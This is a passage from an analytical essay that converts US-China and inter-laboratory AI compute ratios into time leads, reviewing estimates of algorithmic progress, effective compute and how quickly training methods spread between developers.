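Some published ratios compare yearly production, and these are much larger. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111. This ratio doesn't measure the compute available in each country, since American companies sell chips worldwide and Chinese companies still use Nvidia chips from earlier years. Converting it into a lead requires the growth rate of production. At 2.5-fold annual growth, even the lower ratio of 43 converts to a lead of 4.1 years. But counting back that far from 2026 includes 2023, when global sales grew sixfold, and allowing for this shortens the lead to about 3.3 years.

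The leading companies' compute cannot grow faster than the world's stock indefinitely, because they would run out of chips to take over. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their growth must fall to the world's rate unless chip production accelerates. A tenfold ratio between developers would then gradually come to equal a lead of 25 months instead of 20, even if neither developer gained on the other in chips.

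### The "multiyear lead on compute"

Parrack contrasts this lead with one of only a few months in research and development. His ninefold ratio compares the two countries' total AI compute, so the growth rate to use is that of the chip stock. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the ratio equals a lead of 28 months, so "multiyear" is barely accurate for national compute.

The lead of a few months is between each country's best models, which individual laboratories build. Parrack himself gives a compute ratio of about 3.5 between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. That ratio converts to a lead of 11 months at the fourfold growth of OpenAI's compute, or nine at the growth rate of training runs. Using it reduces the compute lead from more than two years to between nine and 11 months, which is closer to the few months between models. Most of the original difference comes from comparing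 a whole country's chips with a single laboratory's models.

Some of Parrack's conclusions still hold, because they use the ratio itself and don't convert it into months. He argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. National compute is the right quantity for that claim. He also calculates that if China put half its compute into research and an American laboratory matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over for deployment. With China's total set at 1 and America's at 9, that is 8.5 divided by 0.5. If three American laboratories each matched the Chinese effort, instead of one, the United States would have 15 times as much left over, which is still a very large advantage.

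The national ratio is less useful for judging whether the United States could pause training without losing its lead, because a country's unused chips don't keep its best laboratory ahead unless that laboratory gets access to them. The head start in compute of nine to 11 months between laboratories is more relevant, but it would shrink if a Chinese laboratory acquired a much larger share of China's chips.

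### What pooling would do to the ratio

The first objection Parrack lists to his argument is that China might pool its compute while the United States does not. The AI Futures Project had built its 2025 scenario on the same idea. At the time, it estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. By that estimate, OpenAI had five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. In the scenario, China starts to concentrate its chips in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027, when two-thirds of them serve one national project.

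That project has 10% of world compute and the largest American one has 15 to 20%, a ratio of 1.5 to 2, which converts to 3.0 to 5.2 months at fivefold growth. These shares cover all of a project's compute, so the fourfold growth of OpenAI's total compute is a closer match and gives 3.5 to 6.0 months. Both ranges are close to the scenario's lag of three to six months, but any ratio between 1.5 and 2 converts to a few months at these growth rates, so this agreement is easy to achieve.

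The group assumed poor enforcement of chip controls, almost complete centralization in China and hardly any in the United States, and called these assumptions conservative. If China's compute were less centralized, so that its project held 5% of world compute instead of 10%, the ratio would be between 3 and 4, and the lead at fourfold annual growth would be 9.5 to 12 months.

Pilz and Khan's estimates assume that China has not pooled its compute, and put Seed at a fifth of OpenAI's level and DeepSeek at a fiftieth. Their ratio between the two countries is also larger, at 8.1 instead of five. If we use 8.1 and keep the scenario's shares within each country, the ratio between the leading projects is 2.4 to 3.2 and the lead is about eight to ten months. OpenAI's present lead over Seed is 14 months by the same method. China could therefore remove four to six months of the American lead in compute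 by reassigning chips it already uses.

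## Effective compute and the estimates of algorithmic progress

Growth rates for training runs, chips and budgets don't account for how well developers use their compute. Two companies that each use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for training can produce very different models if one has better methods. Effective compute combines the amount of compute and the quality of the methods into one number.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI explained the idea with a graph in an essay of February 2026. The horizontal axis is training compute on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis is capability. Models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute fall on a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, because each level of capability now takes less compute. The ratio of the old requirement to the new one is the compute-efficiency gain. If the gain is 3, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with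 the new method gives a model as capable as a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with the old one. Hence

effective compute = training compute × compute-efficiency gain

The gain is measured from a reference date, at which it equals 1. If the gain grows by a factor of a each year and training compute by a factor of g, effective compute grows by a factor of g × a each year, or (g × a)<sup>t</sup> over t years. With g = 5 and a = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. After two years, training compute has grown 25-fold, efficiency ninefold and effective compute 225-fold. In orders of magnitude, the two rates add, 0.70 plus 0.48 a year, so algorithmic progress accounts for about 40% of the growth.

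The observation that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

"Algorithmic" progress here includes anything that lowers the compute requirement, even better training data, which is why Epoch AI often prefers the term "software progress". Cheaper or faster chips do not count, because g already includes them. The product g × a also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, so that the old and new lines on the graph are parallel. If their slopes differ, a varies with the size of the run.

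### The eight-month halving time

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses evaluations of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all on the same few collections of text (Wikipedia articles and an older corpus called the Penn Treebank). The evaluations measure a model's loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next piece of text.

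The researchers began with a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of a training run:

L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no amount of scaling removes. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. The formula doesn't include the date, so it predicts the same loss for a 2013 model and a 2023 model with the same N and D. The newer model usually has a lower loss, and the researchers attributed the difference to algorithmic progress. They replaced N and D with an "effective" model size and an "effective" amount of data, each equal to the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the date. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

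The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper's summary rounds these figures to eight months and 5 to 14. A halving time of H months corresponds to an annual factor of 2<sup>12/H</sup>, so at eight months required compute falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. People usually round 2.8 up to three.

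The estimate's basic weakness is that developers used more compute and better methods in the same years, so the fit can't easily separate the two. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient, but Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data directly shows a gain of that size. They also assumed, in effect, that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Anson Ho has since conceded that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval for the annual factor widened to between 1.5 and 64.

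The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put a lot of effort into post-training, which is how they make reasoning models. In one comparison, the gain from early reasoning models on science and math benchmarks was roughly equal to the gain from using ten times as much compute.

### Prices, a developer's guess, and benchmarks

A more recent estimate uses prices, so it doesn't require knowing how much compute went into training. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Because some of that fall comes from competition and some from better hardware, they looked only at open models, which many companies can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left algorithmic progress of about threefold a year.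 Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, quotes the result for one benchmark of graduate-level science questions as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

However, this figure concerns the cost of running a finished model, while a concerns the cost of training one. A developer can spend more on training to make every later answer cheaper, by training a small model for longer than usual.

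In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. He described innovations as "compute multipliers". A twofold multiplier, for example, lets a company reach a certain score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. He said leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. Amodei can see unpublished methods that outside researchers can't, but he gave no calculation. He also counted running a model more efficiently on the same hardware as an innovation.

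Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, returned to training compute but measured capability with benchmarks instead of text prediction. No single benchmark covers many years, since models soon score close to 100%. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a capability value for each model and a difficulty value for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

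To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k says how much capability a developer gains by adding compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share one training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Improving b by that much is worth as much as multiplying compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. So the central estimate is sixfold a year.

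The result depends heavily on k, which rests on only 12 models. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold progress, while the third gives 20-fold, and the overall range is 1 to 50. A low k means extra compute helps little, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to methods. An ordinary regression on all the models gave 20-fold, but the authors suspected that it, too, did not cleanly separate the effects of compute and methods. Estimating k from all models at once, without also fitting progress over time, gave only 2.7-fold for the most capable models. That estimate is too low because this approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

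Comparing individual models suggests that algorithmic progress is real, whatever its exact rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses that gap to estimate progress of two- to fivefold a year.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching it for the first time. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier algorithmic progress is the yearly gain in what the leading developers can do with a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute, and developers rarely run that experiment.

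Catch-up progress can be faster because a follower can distill the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's performance with about 3% of the training compute. On the graph of capability against compute, distillation moves the lower part of the line to the left without raising the highest capability anyone has reached. Followers also know that the leader's result is possible, and sometimes know roughly how the leader achieved it.

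In December 2025, Scher produced an estimate of catch-up progress that is far above threefold. The method is simple:

- Take an index that averages ten benchmarks, and choose a threshold, such as 30 points.
- Find the first model above the threshold for which there is a compute estimate, and then each later one that got there with less compute than any before it.
- Plot the logarithm of their training compute against release date and fit a straight line. The slope is the rate of progress at that threshold.
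- Repeat for thresholds from 5 to 60 points and combine the slopes.

For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold. A weighted average came to 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold, which people usually round to 60. The weights were a matter of judgment. The most weight went to thresholds in the middle of the range, where more models set the trend. Thresholds of 50 points and above got no weight because only two models defined each line.

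The slopes range from twofold a year at 50 points to 30,000-fold at 45. Excluding the 45-point threshold lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold but hardly changes the median, so the median is the better summary of these data. Scher's overall judgment, which also took other research into account, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

One critic of the analysis thought that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were inflating the result. Their developers had apparently used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make any later model look efficient by comparison. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the claim that they drove the result. The critic still thought that the method is unreliable because its answers range so widely, and that newer models have an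 unfair advantage because developers tune them to the benchmarks. The analysis also understates the compute that reasoning models need, because it counts their training compute but not the extra compute they use to answer.

These objections reduce the estimate, but not to threefold a year. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, and predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher had predicted 20-fold. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That works out to 40-fold a year, though the newer model may have learned from Alibaba's older ones.

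The catch-up rate determines how much compute a follower needs to copy what the leader has already done. At 16-fold a year, a capability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP one year later. The catch-up rate does not show whether the follower could build something the leader has not built yet. The frontier rate determines how fast the leader's effective compute grows. If we also know whose methods the follower uses, we can use the frontier rate to work out how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

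Only the frontier rate belongs in the product g × a. Using 16 or 57 instead would imply that the leader's effective compute grows 80- or 285-fold a year, and would count gains from copying the leader as the leader's own progress.

### What the similar figures count

Three of the estimates are similar: 2.8-fold a year from the scaling law, threefold from prices and fourfold from Amodei. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the agreement is a coincidence because each estimate measures something different. He attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation. Small models learn from the largest ones, so they improve as the largest ones do.

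Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have been modest. He puts the total since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer (the network design behind current language models) and one later correction to how developers sized their models. He treats better data, longer inputs and reasoning as separate kinds of progress, and doubts that reasoning can be measured as a gain in efficiency.

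He objects to Amodei's guess because fourfold progress a year for seven years would make training about 16,000 times as efficient, which he finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster uses only 40% of its capacity, down from 60%. If engineers then restore utilization to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outsider who compares FLOP before the purchase and after the fix will see more compute at the same utilization, so multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress counts the engineers' work twice. Published figures fit this account, since large training runs used between 38% and 55% of their chips' capacity from 2022 to 2025, with no clear upward trend.

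Amodei gave fourfold as the present annual rate, though, not as the average over seven years, and he cited a 2020 paper that had estimated an annual factor of 1.68. If the factor had risen steadily from 1.68 to 4 over those seven years, the total gain would be roughly 800-fold. Byrnes considers that reading too charitable and thinks Amodei's essay implies at least 3,000-fold, but the essay is consistent with either figure.

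As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. He tentatively attributes sixfold of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, fivefold to learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to better use of the hardware and eightfold to better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The split is a rough estimate for a very small model, but it suggests how cost can fall a lot even when a is modest.

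Anson Ho accepts much of the argument about data. He notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, though the two designs do not look that different. Better data, much of it written by other models, probably explains a large part of the gain. This changes what the estimates measure more than it changes their size, since better data still reduces the compute a developer needs. The source of the gain does matter for a follower, which can read about a new network design in a paper but may have to pay for the data.

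### Gains that do not last

Multiplying a by itself for several years assumes that each year's gains still apply in the next, which some critics doubt. Suppose a better filter for web text triples the efficiency of small models in one year, and a new source of math problems triples the efficiency of reasoning models in the next. Measured progress is threefold in each year, but no model is nine times as efficient. A strict filter may even become useless for larger models, because it leaves them too little text.

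Some evidence supports this view. In one comparison of an improved Transformer recipe with the original, on the same data, the gain was about fivefold over six years. Threefold progress every year would have produced a 729-fold gain. But the comparison left out better data, post-training and some changes in network design, so its estimate is a lower bound on total algorithmic progress.

Defenders of the usual method reply that the most important improvements, including the Transformer and probably training for reasoning, have kept working as models grew. They also point to individual cases in the 2024 data of Ho and colleagues where efficiency kept improving for a year and a half or more, at up to about fourfold a year. The objection matters little over a single year, because few gains stop working that soon, but it becomes serious for large compute ratios, which require compounding *a* over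 several years.

### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

The scaling law of 2024 assumes that progress depends on the date. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's values) and the way the network keeps track of word order. Most changes had saved less than half the compute. Undoing them together, along with the move to the Transformer, reduced efficiency 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold reduction predicted by multiplying the separate effects.

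Even with generous allowances for data and other changes that couldn't be tested, the total gain stayed below 100-fold at small scale, far from the historical estimate of 22,000-fold. The next experiments therefore compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, across different model sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about eightfold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to typical 2023 compute budgets, it reached 352-fold.

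The other improvement that depended on scale was the correction to model sizes. Until 2022, many developers followed a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The newer "Chinchilla" rule increases both equally. The mistake cost little in small runs but more in large ones, and correcting it was worth about 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets. All the improvements together came to 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent ones account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. (An earlier version of the paper gave a larger total, which some accounts still quote.)

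If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention is the growing benefit of a few old ideas. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of Transformers that use the same methods but more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a constant factor of two, so measured progress against that baseline is zero. The value of a therefore depends on the algorithm used for comparison, and part of it exists only because g is high.

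*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the standard model, in which capability is the product of algorithms and compute, is wrong for this reason. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a follower with little compute would gain much less from the leader's methods than the leader does.

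The evidence for such strong scale-dependence is still limited. The LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP each, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The paper covers innovations only up to 2023 and has no experiments on data or post-training. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent gains do. Still, the experiments are the most direct evidence so far that no single value of a is valid for every amount of compute.

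### The range of values for a

Tadepalli made the most recent attempt to combine the estimates, in order to study whether AI research could accelerate itself. He pooled four estimates: 3.2-fold from prices, 2.7-fold from the scaling law, 2.5-fold from image recognition, and 1.1-fold from the part of the Gundlach reconstruction that does not depend on scale. He arrived at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He gave the most weight to the cost of running models, which suits his question better than a comparison of training runs.

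Anson Ho's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is much higher: tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He admits the guess might change from day to day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that collects the group's work on the subject, lists nothing published since his essay that revises the rate.

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual factor | Effective compute growth at g = 5 |
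|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | Pre-training at growing scale, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, scaling law | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Running open models | about 3 | 15, if training improves as fast |
| Amodei | A developer's guess, 2025 | about 4 | 20 |
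| Ho and colleagues, benchmarks | Most capable models | 6 | 30 |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | Guess for all training, 2026 | 10 | 50 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up | 16 | does not apply |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up | 57 | does not apply |

The running example uses a = 3, which is close to the historical rate for pre-training and to the price-based figure. This value is probably too low for recent frontier models if one counts post-training and better data, and probably too high for a developer whose compute is not growing.

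## Raw or effective growth: how the answer depends on who has the algorithms

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold compute ratio converts to a lead of 17.2 months. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the same ratio converts to 10.2 months. The answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether the follower has the leader's algorithms.

Dividing ln R by ln g always gives the input lag, which is how long ago the leader had as little compute as the follower has now. Under certain conditions, it also gives the capability lag, which is how long ago the leader's models were only as good as the follower's are now.

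### A formula that includes the algorithms

Let A be the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the follower's, both measured today. If A is 2, the follower needs twice as much compute as the leader to train an equally capable model. Effective compute is training compute times efficiency, so the leader has R × A times the follower's effective compute.

The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g × a each year. It was therefore at the follower's present level T years ago, where

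(g × a)<sup>T</sup> = R × A

Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = (ln R + ln A) / (ln g + ln a)

This formula follows from the definition of effective compute and doesn't come from a published source. It assumes that models with equal effective compute are equally capable. It doesn't depend on how steeply capability rises with effective compute, because it only finds the date at which two amounts of effective compute were equal.

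Dividing ln R by ln g + ln a leaves out ln A, which is correct only if A is 1, meaning the follower's algorithms are as good as the leader's. This assumption is easy to miss because A never appears in the calculation. Using the raw formula to estimate the capability lag also assumes a value of A. With R = 10, g = 5 and a = 3, it gives the right lag only if A is about 4.8.

### From shared algorithms to old ones

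If both sides have the same algorithms, A is 1 and the capability lag is 2.303 / 2.708 years, or 10.2 months. The leader 10.2 months ago had about 2.5 times the compute the follower has now, but its algorithms were 2.5 times less efficient than the ones both use today. The follower has only as much compute as the leader had 17.2 months ago, but it is 10.2 months behind in capability because it uses today's algorithms.

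Now suppose the follower's algorithms, like its compute, match what the leader had 17.2 months ago. Efficiency has improved by a factor of 3<sup>1.43</sup>, or 4.8, since then, so A is 4.8. The lag is (2.303 + 1.572) / 2.708 years, which is again 17.2 months. The raw formula therefore gives the correct lag for the follower's models as well as its compute.

Most followers are probably somewhere in between, and receive the leader's improvements after a diffusion delay of d years. The follower's efficiency is then what the leader's was d years ago, so A = a<sup>d</sup> and ln A = d × ln a. Since ln R equals the input lag times ln g, the formula becomes a weighted average:

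capability lag = w × input lag + (1 − w) × d, where w = ln g / (ln g + ln a)

The weight w is the share of growth in effective compute that comes from raw compute, about 0.59 in this example. With a six-month delay, the capability lag is 0.59 × 17.2 + 0.41 × 6, or 12.6 months. Each extra month of delay adds about 12 days to the lag.

| The follower's algorithms | A | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|
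| Same as the leader's | 1 | 10.2 months |
| Three months old | 1.3 | 11.4 months |
| Six months old | 1.7 | 12.6 months |
| One year old | 3 | 15.1 months |
| As old as its compute level (17.2 months) | 4.8 | 17.2 months |
| Two years old | 9 | 19.9 months |

The last row exceeds the raw answer, so the raw formula doesn't set an upper limit on the capability lag.

### Algorithms that depend on a developer's own compute

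The delay formula treats better algorithms as something that reaches the follower from outside. But developers also find them through their own experiments, which take a lot of compute. Suppose each side's algorithmic efficiency is proportional to its own compute raised to some power s. A leader with R times the compute then has A = R<sup>s</sup>. The leader's efficiency also improves as its compute grows, so a = g<sup>s</sup>. Putting both into the formula gives

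T = (1 + s) ln R / ((1 + s) ln g) = ln R / ln g

The exponent cancels for any s, leaving the raw formula. For g = 5 and a = 3, s is 0.68, and a tenfold compute ratio again gives A = 4.8.

A published model of AI progress leads to this power law. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon of AI agents. This is a measure from the evaluation group METR: the length of the software tasks that agents can complete at a given reliability, in terms of how long the tasks take humans. If q is algorithmic efficiency and X is the compute a developer spends on experiments, their equation for research is

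dq/dt ∝ q<sup>1−β</sup> × X<sup>λ</sup>

Here λ describes how much additional experiments speed up research, and β describes how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by q shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to X<sup>λ</sup> / q<sup>β</sup>. If experimental compute grows steadily, this growth rate settles at a constant, which requires q<sup>β</sup> to grow at the same rate as X<sup>λ</sup>. Efficiency is then proportional to X<sup>λ/β</sup>, so λ/β takes the place of s. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because algorithmic progress slows along with the growth of training compute.

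Getting the raw formula out of this model takes several assumptions:

- Experimental compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with researchers, using estimates for OpenAI in which labor counts for about two-thirds of the input and staff grows 1.6-fold a year. With these estimates, a tenfold compute ratio between two developers with equally large staffs gives an A of 2.1 and a lag of 15 months.
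- Experimental compute stays proportional to training compute. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute but a fifth of its experimental compute, A falls from 4.8 to 3 and the lag is also about 15 months.
- Efficiency has had time to adjust to the amount of compute. The researchers expect this to take only months, so it matters mainly if the ratio has changed recently.
- Each developer learns only from its own experiments. The paper follows one developer over time, so it has no need for a term for what others discover. A comparison of two developers does.

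This conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption. If the follower can copy the leader's results, its efficiency depends on the leader's experiments as well as its own, and the exponent no longer cancels.

The paper's experimental evidence comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share a training recipe, and their time horizons rose with compute along similar straight lines on logarithmic scales. This supports the link between effective compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether experiments produce better algorithms, or who gets them.

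Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast "at equal capability", which bears more directly on how compute affects research. The gain is less than 3.5-fold because research doesn't parallelize perfectly. Since 3.5<sup>0.51</sup> is 1.9, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. By the same rule, a tenfold compute advantage would make research about 3.3 times as fast.

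However, research speed differs from A. A leader that does research 1.9 times as fast pulls ahead until its remaining problems are hard enough to cancel the advantage. How far ahead it gets depends on β, which Parrack's figure doesn't include, and on how much the follower copies. With s = 0.68 and no copying, a 3.5-fold ratio gives an A of 2.4 and a lag of 9.3 months, compared with 5.6 months if both sides have the same algorithms.

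Others agree that compute limits research. Like Anthropic, CNAS expects a compute advantage to reinforce itself by allowing more experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, a lab whose research talent grows a thousandfold while its compute stays the same progresses only 25 times faster. The group also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. These are good reasons to think s is above zero, but none of them measures the efficiency gap between a leader and a follower.

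### How quickly algorithms spread

The AI Futures Project believes that all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other because "algorithmic secrets are leaky". But a one-year gap could exist without any leaks, since the raw formula gives 12 months for the group's estimate of a fivefold compute ratio between the two countries. At a tenfold ratio, a lag of less than a year would be stronger evidence of leaks, because it would require a diffusion delay of less than about four and a half months.

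Epoch AI's April 2026 article on laboratories with little compute gives more specific evidence. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months. In the formula, a seven-month delay gives a capability lag of 13 months.

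These were famous breakthroughs, and rivals had good reason to concentrate on them. A small unpublished improvement to a training recipe might take longer to spread, because outsiders may not know it exists. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need time to train a model with it, perhaps three months.

Chinese companies' use of compute also suggests that copying is incomplete. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would have less need for those experiments if they could get working methods from abroad.

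Algorithms also flow from followers to leaders. Large laboratories read the academic literature and can study open models, and researchers move in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This flow makes it harder for a follower to keep an advantage from its own inventions, which tends to stop A from falling far below 1.

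*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure differences between developers. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and explains each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, release period and developer. The developer's part of the score can be converted into a compute factor. By this measure, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.

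By the same conversion, the published coefficients imply that OpenAI is about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek and 1.5 times as efficient as Qwen, Alibaba's model group. If the sample includes only major developers, these ratios fall to 1.9 and 0.8. With a tenfold compute ratio, the four values of A give lags of between 9 and 17 months, nearly the whole range in dispute. The uncertainty in OpenAI's coefficient alone is large enough that OpenAI may have no advantage, and the compute figures for its models are outside estimates.

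The study is more informative about the field as a whole. Shared progress contributed more than twice as much as company-specific technique to the difference in score between the best model at the start of the period and the best at the end. Mertens and colleagues nevertheless think diffusion may be slower than people often assume, because part of the efficiency gain stays with individual companies. Efficiency also varied within companies. After accounting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A value of A taken from one pair of models may therefore be weak evidence about the companies that made them. The data also exclude reasoning models, so they don't cover the methods developers have worked on most since then.

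### Public methods that favor the larger developer

A can exceed 1 even if every method is public, because some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each piece of text. He supposes, using invented numbers, that this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. On a smooth curve between those points, it would make a follower's training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP about 3.1 times as efficient. A leader at 10<sup>25</sup> would then be 1.3 times as efficient as the follower, although both use the same design.

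In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted real innovations by whether they depend on large amounts of compute. They classify the Transformer and mixture of experts as dependent, and estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold for the first and 7- to 11-fold for the second. Among the methods they classify as independent of scale, a better way of encoding word order and a technique for stabilizing training each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold. If this pattern is typical, the most valuable methods help small developers least.

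Their experiments support this only in part. The experiments used models with about 50 million and 110 million adjustable values, which is tiny by current standards. Two supposedly scale-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient, with factors of 0.67 and 0.52, and the larger one only slightly less efficient, with factors of 0.93 and 0.96. Both methods did better in the larger model, as predicted, but neither produced a gain. The combined benefit of three supposedly scale-independent methods fell from 3.5-fold in the smaller model to 1.8-fold in the larger. If that pattern continued at larger scales, those methods would help the follower more than the leader and reduce A.

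In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year and compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, so the exponent s is about 0.35. By this rough estimate, which covers the Transformer alone, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute gets 2.2 times less benefit from the design, even though it has been public since 2017. Setting A to 2.2 raises the capability lag from 10.2 months to 13.7.

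Because both sides use Transformers, A is 1 if efficiency is measured against the Transformer, but then a is smaller too. At fivefold annual compute growth, scale alone makes the Transformer about 1.7 times as efficient each year relative to the LSTM. New methods therefore account for only part of the threefold annual progress, and measured against the Transformer, they are worth about 1.5-fold a year. With A = 1 and a = 1.5, the lag is again 13.7 months. It would be a mistake to combine A = 1 with a value of a taken from a long historical comparison with older designs.

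Davidson thinks AI companies probably avoid most of this problem because they compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's, so compute has only one year to inflate the gain. In his invented example, a year's progress is about threefold at the new training scale and 2.5-fold at the old one. Setting a to 2.5 lengthens the lag with shared algorithms only from 10.2 to 10.9 months. Scale-dependence is therefore a bigger problem for values of a that come from a decade of data than for a company's recent internal figures, which outsiders seldom see.

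### Followers that are more efficient than the leader

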